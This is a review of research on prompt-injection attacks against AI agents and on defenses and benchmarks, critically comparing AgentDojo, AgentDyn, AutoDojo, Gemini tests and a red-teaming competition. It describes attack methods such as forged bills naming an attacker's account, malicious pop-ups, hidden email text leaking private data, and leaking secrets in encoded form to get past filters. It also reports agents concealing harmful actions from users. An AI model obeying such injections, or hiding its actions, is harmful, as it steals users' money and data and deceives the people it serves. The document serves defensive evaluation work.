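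Meta SecAlign had the best balance, with 55% utility on tasks that require following some instructions in untrusted data. Llama 3.3 70B, the model it is based on, scored only 10%. Li, Wen and colleagues attribute the gain to the defense, but training against injections would not normally raise utility more than fivefold. The original model may have failed to use the tools correctly for some other reason, which would make it a poor baseline.

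CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models in the study. Its zero attack success rate is therefore little evidence of security on these tasks, since an agent that stops early may never reach the injection. Li, Wen and colleagues attribute the failures to CaMeL's fixed plan. Security policies that did not suit the new tasks might also have contributed, since people have to write them by hand, according to Li, Liu and colleagues.

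Several of these defenses had looked much better on AgentDojo. The next table compares GPT-4o mini's results on AgentDojo, from Li, Liu and colleagues, with its results on AgentDyn, from Li, Wen and colleagues. Utility is measured under attack.

| Defense | Utility: AgentDojo | Utility: AgentDyn | Attack success: AgentDojo | Attack success: AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 35.7% | 30.7% | 50.0% |
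| Prompt Sandwiching | 47.1% | 37.8% | 15.5% | 33.8% |
| Spotlighting | 41.0% | 35.8% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| ProtectAI | 21.2% | 0.9% | 13.0% | 1.4% |
| Tool filter | 50.4% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| CaMeL | 35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 45.6% | 3.8% | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| DRIFT | 50.9% | 19.3% | 1.4% | 3.4% |

An agent with the tool filter completed slightly more tasks under attack than an undefended agent on AgentDojo, but about an eighth as many on AgentDyn. Progent's utility fell almost as far, while attack success rates against both defenses hardly changed.

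DRIFT kept the most utility of the four system-level defenses. Hao Li was the lead author of both DRIFT and AgentDyn, but also led the work on PIGuard, which did very badly on AgentDyn.

### Why the defenses lost so much

Replanning may not explain the whole loss, because AgentDyn also added helpful instructions, extra steps and more tools. Even without a defense, GPT-4o's utility under attack fell from 100% on two-step tasks to 23.6% on tasks with more than ten steps. Li, Wen and colleagues attribute Progent's losses mainly to the larger number of tools. Progent made mistakes about which tools to allow, and these built up until it blocked almost everything useful. Running the same purchase with and without the password request would isolate the effect of replanning.

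Li, Wen and colleagues also told the agents in AgentDyn to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation, because they often stopped to ask when something unexpected happened. This let the tests run automatically but removed a sensible precaution. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting on AgentDojo, and suggests that training models to do this for sensitive actions may be an effective defense. DRIFT and Progent can both consult the user, so with a user available they might complete more tasks than AgentDyn's results suggest, though the user would have more work to do.

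Later designers have adopted both the AgentDyn benchmark and its criticism of long plans. *StepGuard* (2026) tests its defense on AgentDyn as well as AgentDojo. *ActGuard* (2026) has the agent predict only which tools it might use at the next step. If the agent chooses a tool it didn't predict, the defense examines the choice more closely but doesn't automatically forbid it, so the agent can change course when it learns something new.

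### The attack that stayed the same

AgentDyn changes the user's task but by default keeps AgentDojo's "important message" attack. This attack succeeded only 0.37% of the time against undefended GPT-5 mini and 0.87% against undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li, Wen and colleagues suspected that developers had trained newer models on such widely used attacks, so they focused their main analysis on older models.

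Progent reduced the attack success rate on GPT-5 mini from 0.37% to zero, while utility without an attack fell from 65% to 23.33%. The test shows a real loss of utility but gives almost no evidence of how well Progent would protect against a stronger attack.

Li, Wen and colleagues also wrote attacks by hand to suit their scenarios and tried them on three undefended models. The success rate rose from 0.4% to 2.1% for GPT-5 mini, from 5.0% to 5.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 0.9% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They acknowledge that their attacks are weak against frontier models and say their main aim was to measure usefulness. They also conclude that attack research lags behind defense research.

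That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results of Nasr and colleagues, whose search succeeded 75% of the time against an undefended GPT-5 Mini on AgentDojo. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that the low attack success rates on AgentDyn came largely from its fixed attack. AgentDyn therefore gives strong evidence that many defenses are less useful than they seemed, but much weaker evidence about how secure they are.

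## Benchmarks that rewrite the attack for each defense, 2026

An adaptive search like that of Nasr and colleagues can find weaknesses that AgentDyn's fixed attack misses, but it takes hundreds of queries per case, and people have to choose the attacks and check the results. Few teams that publish a defense can repeat that work. In 2026 several groups tried to turn the adaptive attacker into a program that anyone could run on a new defense with modest resources.

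### The case for a fixed test

Testing a stored attack prompt takes only one answer from the target model. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate how much computation it takes to search for a prompt instead. PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak for another, can use 60 answers from each model. At 500 tokens per answer, that is 60,000 forward passes for a single harmful request, not counting the judge's grading. The researchers still count PAIR among the efficient methods, because GCG needs several times as many passes.

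Stored prompts also make results easier to compare, because an adaptive attack has many settings that another team may not copy exactly. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B in several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on how the software marked the parts of the conversation, which tokens the search could use and the numerical precision of the model's weights. Removing the system message cut it to 47%. In another test, mishandling one invisible space token lowered the success rate by 28%.

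The paper mostly criticizes current practice, but it also presents the opposing view that the field's shortcuts have practical reasons. Beyer and colleagues accept that university researchers often cannot afford full-size experiments, and that a noisy result from a few prompts can still offer insight or show that an idea works. They reply that using fewer prompts saves less than it seems to. When every team picks its own small subset, later teams have to rerun all the earlier methods on theirs, so the field as a whole spends more. Small subsets also hide real differences. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%.

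These are good arguments for standard procedures, but a fixed list of attacks can still miss a defense's weaknesses. A benchmark can instead keep the search procedure fixed and let the attack text change. AutoAttack took a similar approach with image classifiers, but it ran the same four attacks on every model. A language model that writes the attacks can at least try something different when a defense blocks the first attempt.

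### How AutoDojo rewrites an injection

AutoDojo, by Ma and colleagues, adds such an attacker to AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The attacker controls some of the text the agent will read, such as a hotel review or a bill, and wants the agent to take a particular action, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attacker doesn't know the user's request or which defense is in place, can't see the agent's reasoning, and learns only how often each attempt worked. Ma and colleagues consider this feedback realistic because a thief can count the payments that arrive.

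The program starts with injections from existing attacks, tries them on the defended agent and ranks them. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the top five with their scores and writes a diagnosis of what worked, what failed and which kind of defense might be responsible. It then writes one new injection, usually by changing a single feature of a successful one or combining two. AutoDojo tries this on the user tasks that read the same content and gives it the score

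S(x) = number of those tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal when injection x is present.

AutoDojo adds the new injection to the ranking and begins the next round. If one approach stops improving, the program makes the model switch to another. After six rounds, AutoDojo returns the best injection it has written.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on five models, using 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. They left out the office workspace because agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in over half of its cases. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. "Static" means AgentDojo's usual "important message."

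| Defense | Static attack | AutoDojo | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
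| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

PIGuard went from a perfect score to 28.0%. DataFilter, a language model trained to delete injected instructions from tool results, went from 12.6% to 33.4%. In one case where PIGuard failed, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file that the attacker partly controlled. The static attack addressed the agent directly, and PIGuard deleted nearly all of it. AutoDojo instead wrote an ordinary-looking bill with the attacker's account as the payee. No sentence in it read like a command, so PIGuard removed nothing and the agent paid the attacker.

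In several rows, AutoDojo did worse than the static attack it started from, because Ma and colleagues did not let it return one of its starting injections even when nothing it wrote was better. They wanted to measure what rewriting adds. A real attacker would use whichever version worked best, so the higher figure in each row is the safer estimate of the risk.

AutoDojo also beat four earlier automated attacks against most of the defenses. The comparison favored AutoDojo somewhat, because some of its starting injections came from two of those attacks, and all four ran on smaller budgets than their designers had used. When Ma and colleagues gave the two reinforcement-learning attacks their usual training budgets, both improved against nearly every defense, but AutoDojo was still the strongest against eight of the ten.

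The static attack was too weak against Claude Haiku 4.5 to show whether a defense helped, as it was against GPT-5 mini in earlier tests. It succeeded against the undefended model only 0.3% of the time, or about one case in 389, so PIGuard's 0.0% is almost no evidence about PIGuard's effectiveness. AutoDojo raised the undefended rate only to 1.8%, which still left very little for a defense to prevent.

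### Checking where a value came from

CaMeL and ROPE held up better than the filters because they don't rely on recognizing malicious text. ROPE tracks the origin of each sensitive value in a tool call, such as the account number in a payment, and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content instead of the user. CaMeL makes a similar check against its security policies. AutoDojo can reword a fake bill, but rewording doesn't change where the account number came from.

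A genuine payee's account number also comes from the bill, so a very strict rule would block the payment the user wanted. Somebody has to decide which sources are acceptable for which values, and the protection is only as good as those decisions. On GPT-4o-mini, ROPE stopped every attack in the banking environment but let through 11.4% of AutoDojo's attacks in Slack. It reduced utility by 7 percentage points on that model and by about 10 on GPT-5.4 mini. CaMeL reduced GPT-4o-mini's utility far more, from 66.7% to 26.3%.

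AutoDojo mostly varies wording and presentation, which suits it to attacking filters. An attacker who studied ROPE's policies and looked for values left unprotected would be a harder test. Xinhang Ma was also the lead author of ROPE, so an outside group would be best placed to run that test. The result did carry over to AgentDyn, where AutoDojo succeeded 2.9% of the time against ROPE on GPT-4o-mini and utility fell only from 46.7% to 43.3%. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL there because it needs a new set of policies for each environment.

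DRIFT was more vulnerable to reworded attacks because a language model judges some of the agent's actions, and an attacker can try to word the attack so that the model approves them. AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Vague requests

Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks by how much each request left to outside content. Some requests specify everything, such as a change of address that includes the new address. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file. In the vaguest requests, the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list.

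Attacks succeeded more often when the request was less specific. With no defense, the static attack against GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request was fully specified, 63.9% when it lacked details and 87.5% when it left the action open. The pattern persisted with filters in place. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo's success rates were 17.3%, 31.1% and 54.2%, respectively.

The likely reason is that an agent told to follow a to-do list is supposed to obey text written by someone else. An injected item can look exactly like the others on the list, so the agent and the filter have little to distinguish it by. Progent and DRIFT kept attack success rates to at most about 10% in every group, partly because their plans for such tasks often permit only reading. This restriction stops an injected item from making the agent send money, but it also stops the agent from finishing most to-do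 lists.

The evidence for the vaguest group is thin. Only four of the 57 AgentDojo tasks belong to it, and they produce 24 cases, so the 54.2% is 13 successes. AgentDyn has 12 such tasks. The pattern appeared again in its GitHub and shopping environments but not in its daily-life environment, where undefended GPT-4o-mini was highly vulnerable in all three groups. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent followed similar steps there regardless of the user's request, so it encountered the injections equally often in each group.

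### PIGuard at 28% and at 71%

Nasr and colleagues had reported a 71% success rate against PIGuard, compared with AutoDojo's 28.0%, but the two studies tested different attackers on different agents. The fixed attack never worked in either study, so both results show that PIGuard's original score was misleading.

The 71% came from attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the same search succeeded every time when the model had no defense. AutoDojo attacked GPT-4o-mini and succeeded only about half the time even without a defense. Nasr and colleagues built an injection for each case, could use hundreds of queries and saw PIGuard's confidence score. AutoDojo generated six injections, had to find one that worked for several different users and was given only the number of successes.

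Ma and colleagues varied some of these conditions on GPT-4o-mini. Doubling the number of rounds to 12 raised the success rate against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%. Telling the attacker which user tasks each injection had succeeded on raised the rate in the travel environment from 8.6% to 15.7%. But showing the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure lowered the overall rate to 23.4%. The attacker focused on getting past the filter and wrote injections so mild that the agent ignored them.

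None of these changes alone brings the success rate close to 71%, and nobody has varied them all together. The choice of agent probably matters a great deal, because the standard version of AutoDojo succeeded only 4.6% of the time against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each figure is a lower bound for one kind of attacker: 28.0% for a stranger who can post a document and count the results, and 71% for someone with more information and far more attempts.

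### Tasks the search has not seen

AutoDojo selects injections by how well they do on a set of user tasks, then reports their success on the same tasks. This can overstate how well an attack would work in use, because the injection may be fitted to those tasks. Hofer and colleagues guarded against this in their study of agents with no added defense. In their tree search, GPT-5 writes several versions of an injection, a smaller model scores the agent's responses from 1 to 10, and only the best versions continue. For the general-purpose version of the attack, they ran the search on 18 pairs of user and attacker tasks. They then tested the result on 80 pairs, including all the pairs from a travel environment that was not used in the search.

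On the small model Qwen3-4B, the attack succeeded 45.2% of the time overall and almost as often in the travel environment. On GPT-5, it succeeded 4.7% of the time overall and never in the travel environment. A test that reused the search's own tasks would not have shown that drop. AutoDojo's figures may be inflated in the same way, although with only six new injections per target it has fewer chances to overfit than a long search.

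The 4.7% is an average over repeated attempts, and a persistent attacker would do better. Across four separate searches, at least one attempt succeeded for 30% of the task pairs. The successful injections resembled AutoDojo's fake bill. Blunt orders falsely attributed to a system administrator worked well on Qwen3-4B but rarely on GPT-5, which was more vulnerable to text that fitted the surrounding document. GPT-5 also often asked the user for more details before acting, which stopped many attacks.

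Results also depend on which model writes the attacks. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini as the attacker, the general-purpose attack's success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% on GPT-5. A low score can therefore reflect a weak attacker, and these benchmarks will need to be rerun as better models appear.

Hofer and colleagues also report that attacks built on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Token strings that GCG had found on Qwen3-4B worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study did not try plain-language injections from Qwen3-4B on GPT-5, so the finding applies only to gradient-based strings. GPT-5's resistance to fake orders suggests that many such injections would have failed too.

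Cost also favored plain language. One general-purpose tree search took about 2.4 hours, compared with 21.9 hours for GCG.

### Pop-ups on a fixed background

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that read screenshots. Its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, puts a pop-up on a picture of a real website. The pop-up might be a notice that the user's session has expired or a request to allow notifications. Its button leads to a fake sign-in page, a permission request or a malicious download. The harmful address appears only in the page's code, so a defense that checks only the screenshot cannot find it.

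The attacker receives a description of the defense and may try up to ten versions of each page. Between tries, a language model changes the pop-up's words and the page's appearance based on the defense's feedback. Zhang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 91.99% across 11 defenses for agents that use both the screenshot and the page's list of buttons and links. For agents that use only the screenshot, the average is 91.87% across ten defenses.

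Those averages are high mainly because most of the defenses had little effect even before the attacker adapted. The original pop-ups succeeded 89.3% and 92.0% of the time with no defense, and still averaged about 81% and 78% against the same defenses. Rewriting the pages added roughly 11 and 14 percentage points, and most of that increase came from a few defenses.

| Defense | Page list and screenshot: fixed | Page list and screenshot: rewritten | Screenshot only: fixed | Screenshot only: rewritten |
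|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard did well at first partly because the static test always used the same kind of page. SnapGuard measures how visually complex a screenshot is, and the benchmark's pages had plain, uniform borders that pushed most of them below its alarm threshold. Much of that protection disappeared once the attacker could change the background.

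The rewritten attacks were also tested under fixed conditions. Each website was a single saved screenshot with one user task, and the attacker knew both. Zhang and colleagues ran each finished page three more times, but with the same background and task. That is fair for an attacker who knows which page and task the agent will face, but it doesn't show whether the pop-up would work if the page's contents changed. The main agent was also a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Pages that had succeeded against it worked 84% to 95% of the time on two other open models, so the weakness is not limited to Qwen, but the paper tests none of the leading commercial models.

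### Fifteen rounds against a forgetful defender

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or reviewing a paper fairly. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and defended. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw every earlier reply, while the defender began each round with no memory of earlier ones.

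In the first round, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against Opus, 0.0% against GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, the success rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising. The conference abstract of *Adaptive Adversaries* gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.

More tries would raise the success rate even for an attacker that learned nothing, so Jain and colleagues ran a separate test on three scenarios. With the same 15 tries, an attacker that could see the earlier rounds won 13 of 36 contests, while one that could not see them won none. This is direct evidence that the first attacker won more often because it learned from the defender's replies.

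The size of the rise is less certain. Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which builds some of the increase into the test. The defender's lack of memory also helps the attacker. In another experiment, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. A defender without memory is a good model of an agent that handles each incoming email separately, but a poor model of one in a long conversation.

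The averages don't show that Opus and Gemini had very different weaknesses. In a larger test of the password scenario, attacks succeeded in 30 of 60 contests against Opus and 3 of 60 against Gemini. Attacks that forged a higher review score for a paper succeeded in 26 of 60 contests against Gemini and none against Opus. Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions. Successful score forgeries fell from 13 of 45 to zero, but the password leaked as often as before.

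They also saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The saved attacks worked 67.2% of the time on the model they had beaten and 11.8% on the others. Saved attacks let other researchers inspect and partly reproduce a result, which answers one argument for fixed tests. But these attacks are a poor way to compare models, because each set was built to beat a particular model.

### A filter that knew the secrets

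*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* used many more rounds. The attacker, acting as the user, tried to extract three secrets from the model's instructions with ten prompts per round. The defense that put security rules at both ends of the instructions had leaked only trivial fragments after 25 rounds, but it leaked its secrets at round 277. Defenses that relied on the model to follow its instructions failed at rounds ranging from 49 to 277, so a benchmark that stops after six or fifteen rounds may miss such failures.

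None of the 15,000 attacks got past the output filter, but the design of the test made any other result very unlikely. The filter was given the secrets in advance and searched each answer for them. The scoring program counted an attack as successful if it found the same secrets in the answer, so the filter would already have blocked almost any answer that the scorer would count as a leak.

If a model had spelled a password letter by letter or put it in a simple code, its output would have passed the filter, and the scorer would have recorded no leak. The paper acknowledges this gap. This gap also affected the attacker, who improved prompts according to their scores. Since a coded leak scored zero, even another 15,000 attacks would not have shown the attacker that coding the answer worked.

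This kind of filter is still useful because it reliably stops a model from printing a known password in plain text, but it cannot help when the harm is a payment or a deleted file. Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

### Cases chosen because they were vulnerable

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) make what looks like the cleanest comparison of static and adaptive attacks. They ran both kinds on AgentDojo against a range of published defenses and took the most successful attack of each kind for each defense. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of these attacks rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. Across both Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average increase was 15.8 percentage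 points.

The two figures come from different sets of cases, however. The static attacks were run on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on all of them, so He and colleagues used 40, favoring cases in which a simple attack had already beaten the undefended model. Static attacks would probably have done better on those 40 too, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases. Running the static attacks on the same 40 would show how much. Picking the best of six adaptive attacks on so few cases could also raise the rate by chance.

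He and colleagues wanted the comparison to justify a new defense, RETA, which trains the agent on attacks that another model generates. Earlier attempts at such training had mixed results. In their own first attempt, the generated attacks all came to resemble two familiar types, and after training, the agent's failure rate on a different type rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues retrained the detector WARD on their pop-ups and cut the attack success rate to zero, but the detector raised false alarms on 38.9% to 76.7% of harmless versions of the same pop-ups. They measured the improvement on the original pop-ups, so it doesn't show how well the retrained detector would handle pop-ups rewritten to evade it.

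RETA rewards the attacking model for finding new kinds of tricks as well as for succeeding. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether it follows from the user's request. He and colleagues ran six adaptive attacks against the trained agents, and each succeeded less than 10% of the time. The average was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. Selecting vulnerable cases made the older defenses look worse, but it made this test harder for RETA, so the low rates are more impressive than they would be on ordinary cases. With only 40 cases, though, each success changes an attack's rate by 2.5 points.

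## How developers and government institutes test agents, 2025–2026

By 2025, some AI developers and government institutes were also writing attacks specifically for the model they were testing. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published one such test in January 2025.

### New attacks on a resistant model

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model was among the best at resisting injections on AgentDojo. In the office workspace, the benchmark's strongest existing attack succeeded only 11% of the time.

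CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model, using a random selection of user tasks from the workspace environment, and tested them on other tasks there. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker would not have needed to know exactly which environment the agent was working in.

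Testing on held-back tasks avoids the overfitting that may have inflated AutoDojo's figures. The team reported only the strongest of its new attacks, but picking a lucky result would not explain a gap of 70 percentage points. The 11% figure was accurate for old attacks but far too low as an estimate of what a motivated attacker could do.

CAISI's staff also spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding more serious goals for the attacker. In the new tasks, the attacker tries to make the agent run a program from an untrusted address, send out all of the user's cloud files, or email a personalized phishing link to everyone the user is meeting. The agent often complied. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released its additions as *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

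Across five injection tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. That average gives a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as a malicious program running on the user's computer. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately. Attacks that ran the malicious program were highly damaging and often succeeded. Attacks that stole and deleted the user's largest files succeeded less often but would also do great harm.

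CAISI then tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have worked at least once in 25 tries. The 80% rate therefore suggests that the attacks differed widely, with some succeeding on most tries and about a fifth failing on all 25.

### Google's automated attackers

Google could not write attacks by hand fast enough to keep up with new versions of Gemini, so it built programs to search for attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes tests in which the attacker sends the user an email or calendar invitation containing hidden text. The user asks Gemini to summarize it, and the hidden text is meant to make Gemini pass on private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number.

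Google used three searches to measure the danger. In the actor-critic search, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, based on how likely the target is to follow them. Beam search adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that make the target more likely to follow it. The third, a tree search like the one Hofer and colleagues used, relies only on the target's output. It scores a failed attempt by how many edits would turn Gemini's response into the function call the attacker wants.

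Each step of the searches tested an injection on 25 to 50 randomly chosen conversations. Google then tested the finished injections on 500 new conversations containing different private data. Within each test, however, every user made the same request, such as "Summarize my last email."

In every setting, at least one search found an injection that worked on more than 70% of the new conversations against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce.

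Google next tested eight defenses in the calendar setting. It built the injections for the fixed test by running the three searches against the undefended model, and those for the adaptive test by running the searches with the defense in place. The table gives the highest success rate among the three searches.

| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
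| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that sees the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that sees the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adaptation helped the attacker against six of the defenses, but the perplexity filter and the classifier that sees the retrieved text looked better under adaptive attack. Google suspects a problem like gradient masking. If Google had run only the adaptive test, it would have reported a 14.8% attack success rate for a classifier that let through 68.2% of injections built without knowledge of it. The paper recommends running both adaptive and non-adaptive tests.

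The two defenses that did best may owe part of their success to the narrow task, and Google says both kinds of defense probably overfit to it. The warning tells Gemini not to reveal private information, so it would also hinder a user who wanted to share some. The last classifier judges whether Gemini's action makes sense given the user's request alone. Since every user in this test wanted only a summary, any change to a calendar entry was suspicious. The classifier would have a much harder time with tasks like those in AgentDyn, where the agent has to act on instructions it finds along the way.

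### What adversarial training gained

Google then used its searches to train Gemini 2.5. It collected successful injections, had another program rewrite them into thousands of varied examples, and paired each with a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

Google first tested Gemini 2.5 on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts with injections built for Gemini 2.0, involving five tools that were absent from the training. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Google then repeated the searches for injections, this time directly against Gemini 2.5.

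| Search | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

*Lessons from Defending Gemini* reports that training reduced attack success by an average of about 47%, meaning 47 percentage points, from 89.4% to 42.1%. But an attacker would choose the best search, and against the calendar tool its success rate fell by only 5.4 points. Training nearly eliminated attacks that relied on random tokens but did much less to stop plain-language ones.

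The tests included a new tool and new conversations, but the attacks came from the same search methods as the training data. The paper acknowledges that protection against other kinds of attack is therefore unknown.

Google included the training data in Gemini 2.5 after finding no noticeable loss on ordinary tasks. Its researchers write that without the adaptive tests, using only the fixed set, they would have concluded that the model was more robust than it was. They recommend several layers of defense. For example, adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the tree search's success rate in the calendar setting from 94.6% to 6.2%.

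### A public competition

Google ran its searches against its own models, whereas *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 models from several developers under the same rules. The data come from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

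The participants could revise their attacks as often as they liked, but the test conditions stayed the same. Each scenario was a prepared conversation with one marked place for the attacker's text, such as a marketing email or a comment in a code file. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken that action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final answer hid the action from the user.

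Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn, because real attackers would know much less than the participants. That extra knowledge raises the rates, but the design also lowers them by including all failed attempts in the denominator, even beginners' experiments, and by counting a success only if the participant submitted it for judging.

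The concealment rule also excluded many harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also passed the check on the final answer, which gives the 8.5%. If a bank's agent sends money to a thief, the bank loses the money even if the agent mentions the transfer afterward.

Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them (35%). The 0.5% describes a typical attempt on Opus, while the 35% is closer to what a large group of persistent attackers could achieve. Opus is the most resistant model by either measure.

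Dziemian and colleagues then collected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hofer and colleagues similarly found that gradient-based strings from small models transferred poorly to GPT-5. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks taken from weaker ones will therefore get a reassuring result even if the model is vulnerable to other attacks.

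This also affects the paper's comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. The stored attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, but they included attacks written for the older model and none written for the newer one. Some of the improvement may be real, but Google's drop from 92% to 18% came from the same kind of comparison.

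A few skilled people had a large influence on the results. One participant wrote a group of 63 attacks that used nearly the same text, which presented the task as a simulation with a fake control panel. Versions of this text worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The success rate also varied with the kind of agent, at 4.82% for agents that called tools, 3.13% for agents that operated a screen and 2.51% for coding agents.

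The organizers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and gave the British and American institutes the full data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the institute will use the data to improve its measurements. It does not report any developer delaying or changing a release because of the competition.

Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models, because stored attacks quickly become outdated. It published only 95 of the attacks, choosing ones that had succeeded against Qwen but failed against every closed model. This limits misuse, but the public set is nearly useless for testing the competition's closed models, which have already resisted every attack in it.

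### What developers report

Developers release most major models with a system card that describes their tests. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates its prompt-injection results by type of agent, number of tries and whether extra safeguards were on. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 tries, even without safeguards. Against an agent that operated a graphical interface, a single try without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 tries, at least one attack succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

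If every try were independent and had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one success would be nearly certain long before the 200th try. A constant chance of about 0.8% per try would be enough to reach 78.6%. The 17.8% and 78.6% figures are consistent only if some scenarios were very easy to break and others very hard. The number of scenarios may also have been small, since 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14. If there were 14, the safeguards protected three of the 11 that were broken without them.

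Attempts against one scenario share the same model, page and goal, so whatever stops one injection often stops the next. But if the attacker learns from failures, later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of repeated attempts, as CAISI and Anthropic did.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 has a much lower figure. Digital Applied (2026), a company that analyzed the card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If this means that 0.41% of scenarios broke within 200 attempts, the agent was extremely resistant. But if it means that 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, a persistent attacker would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts.

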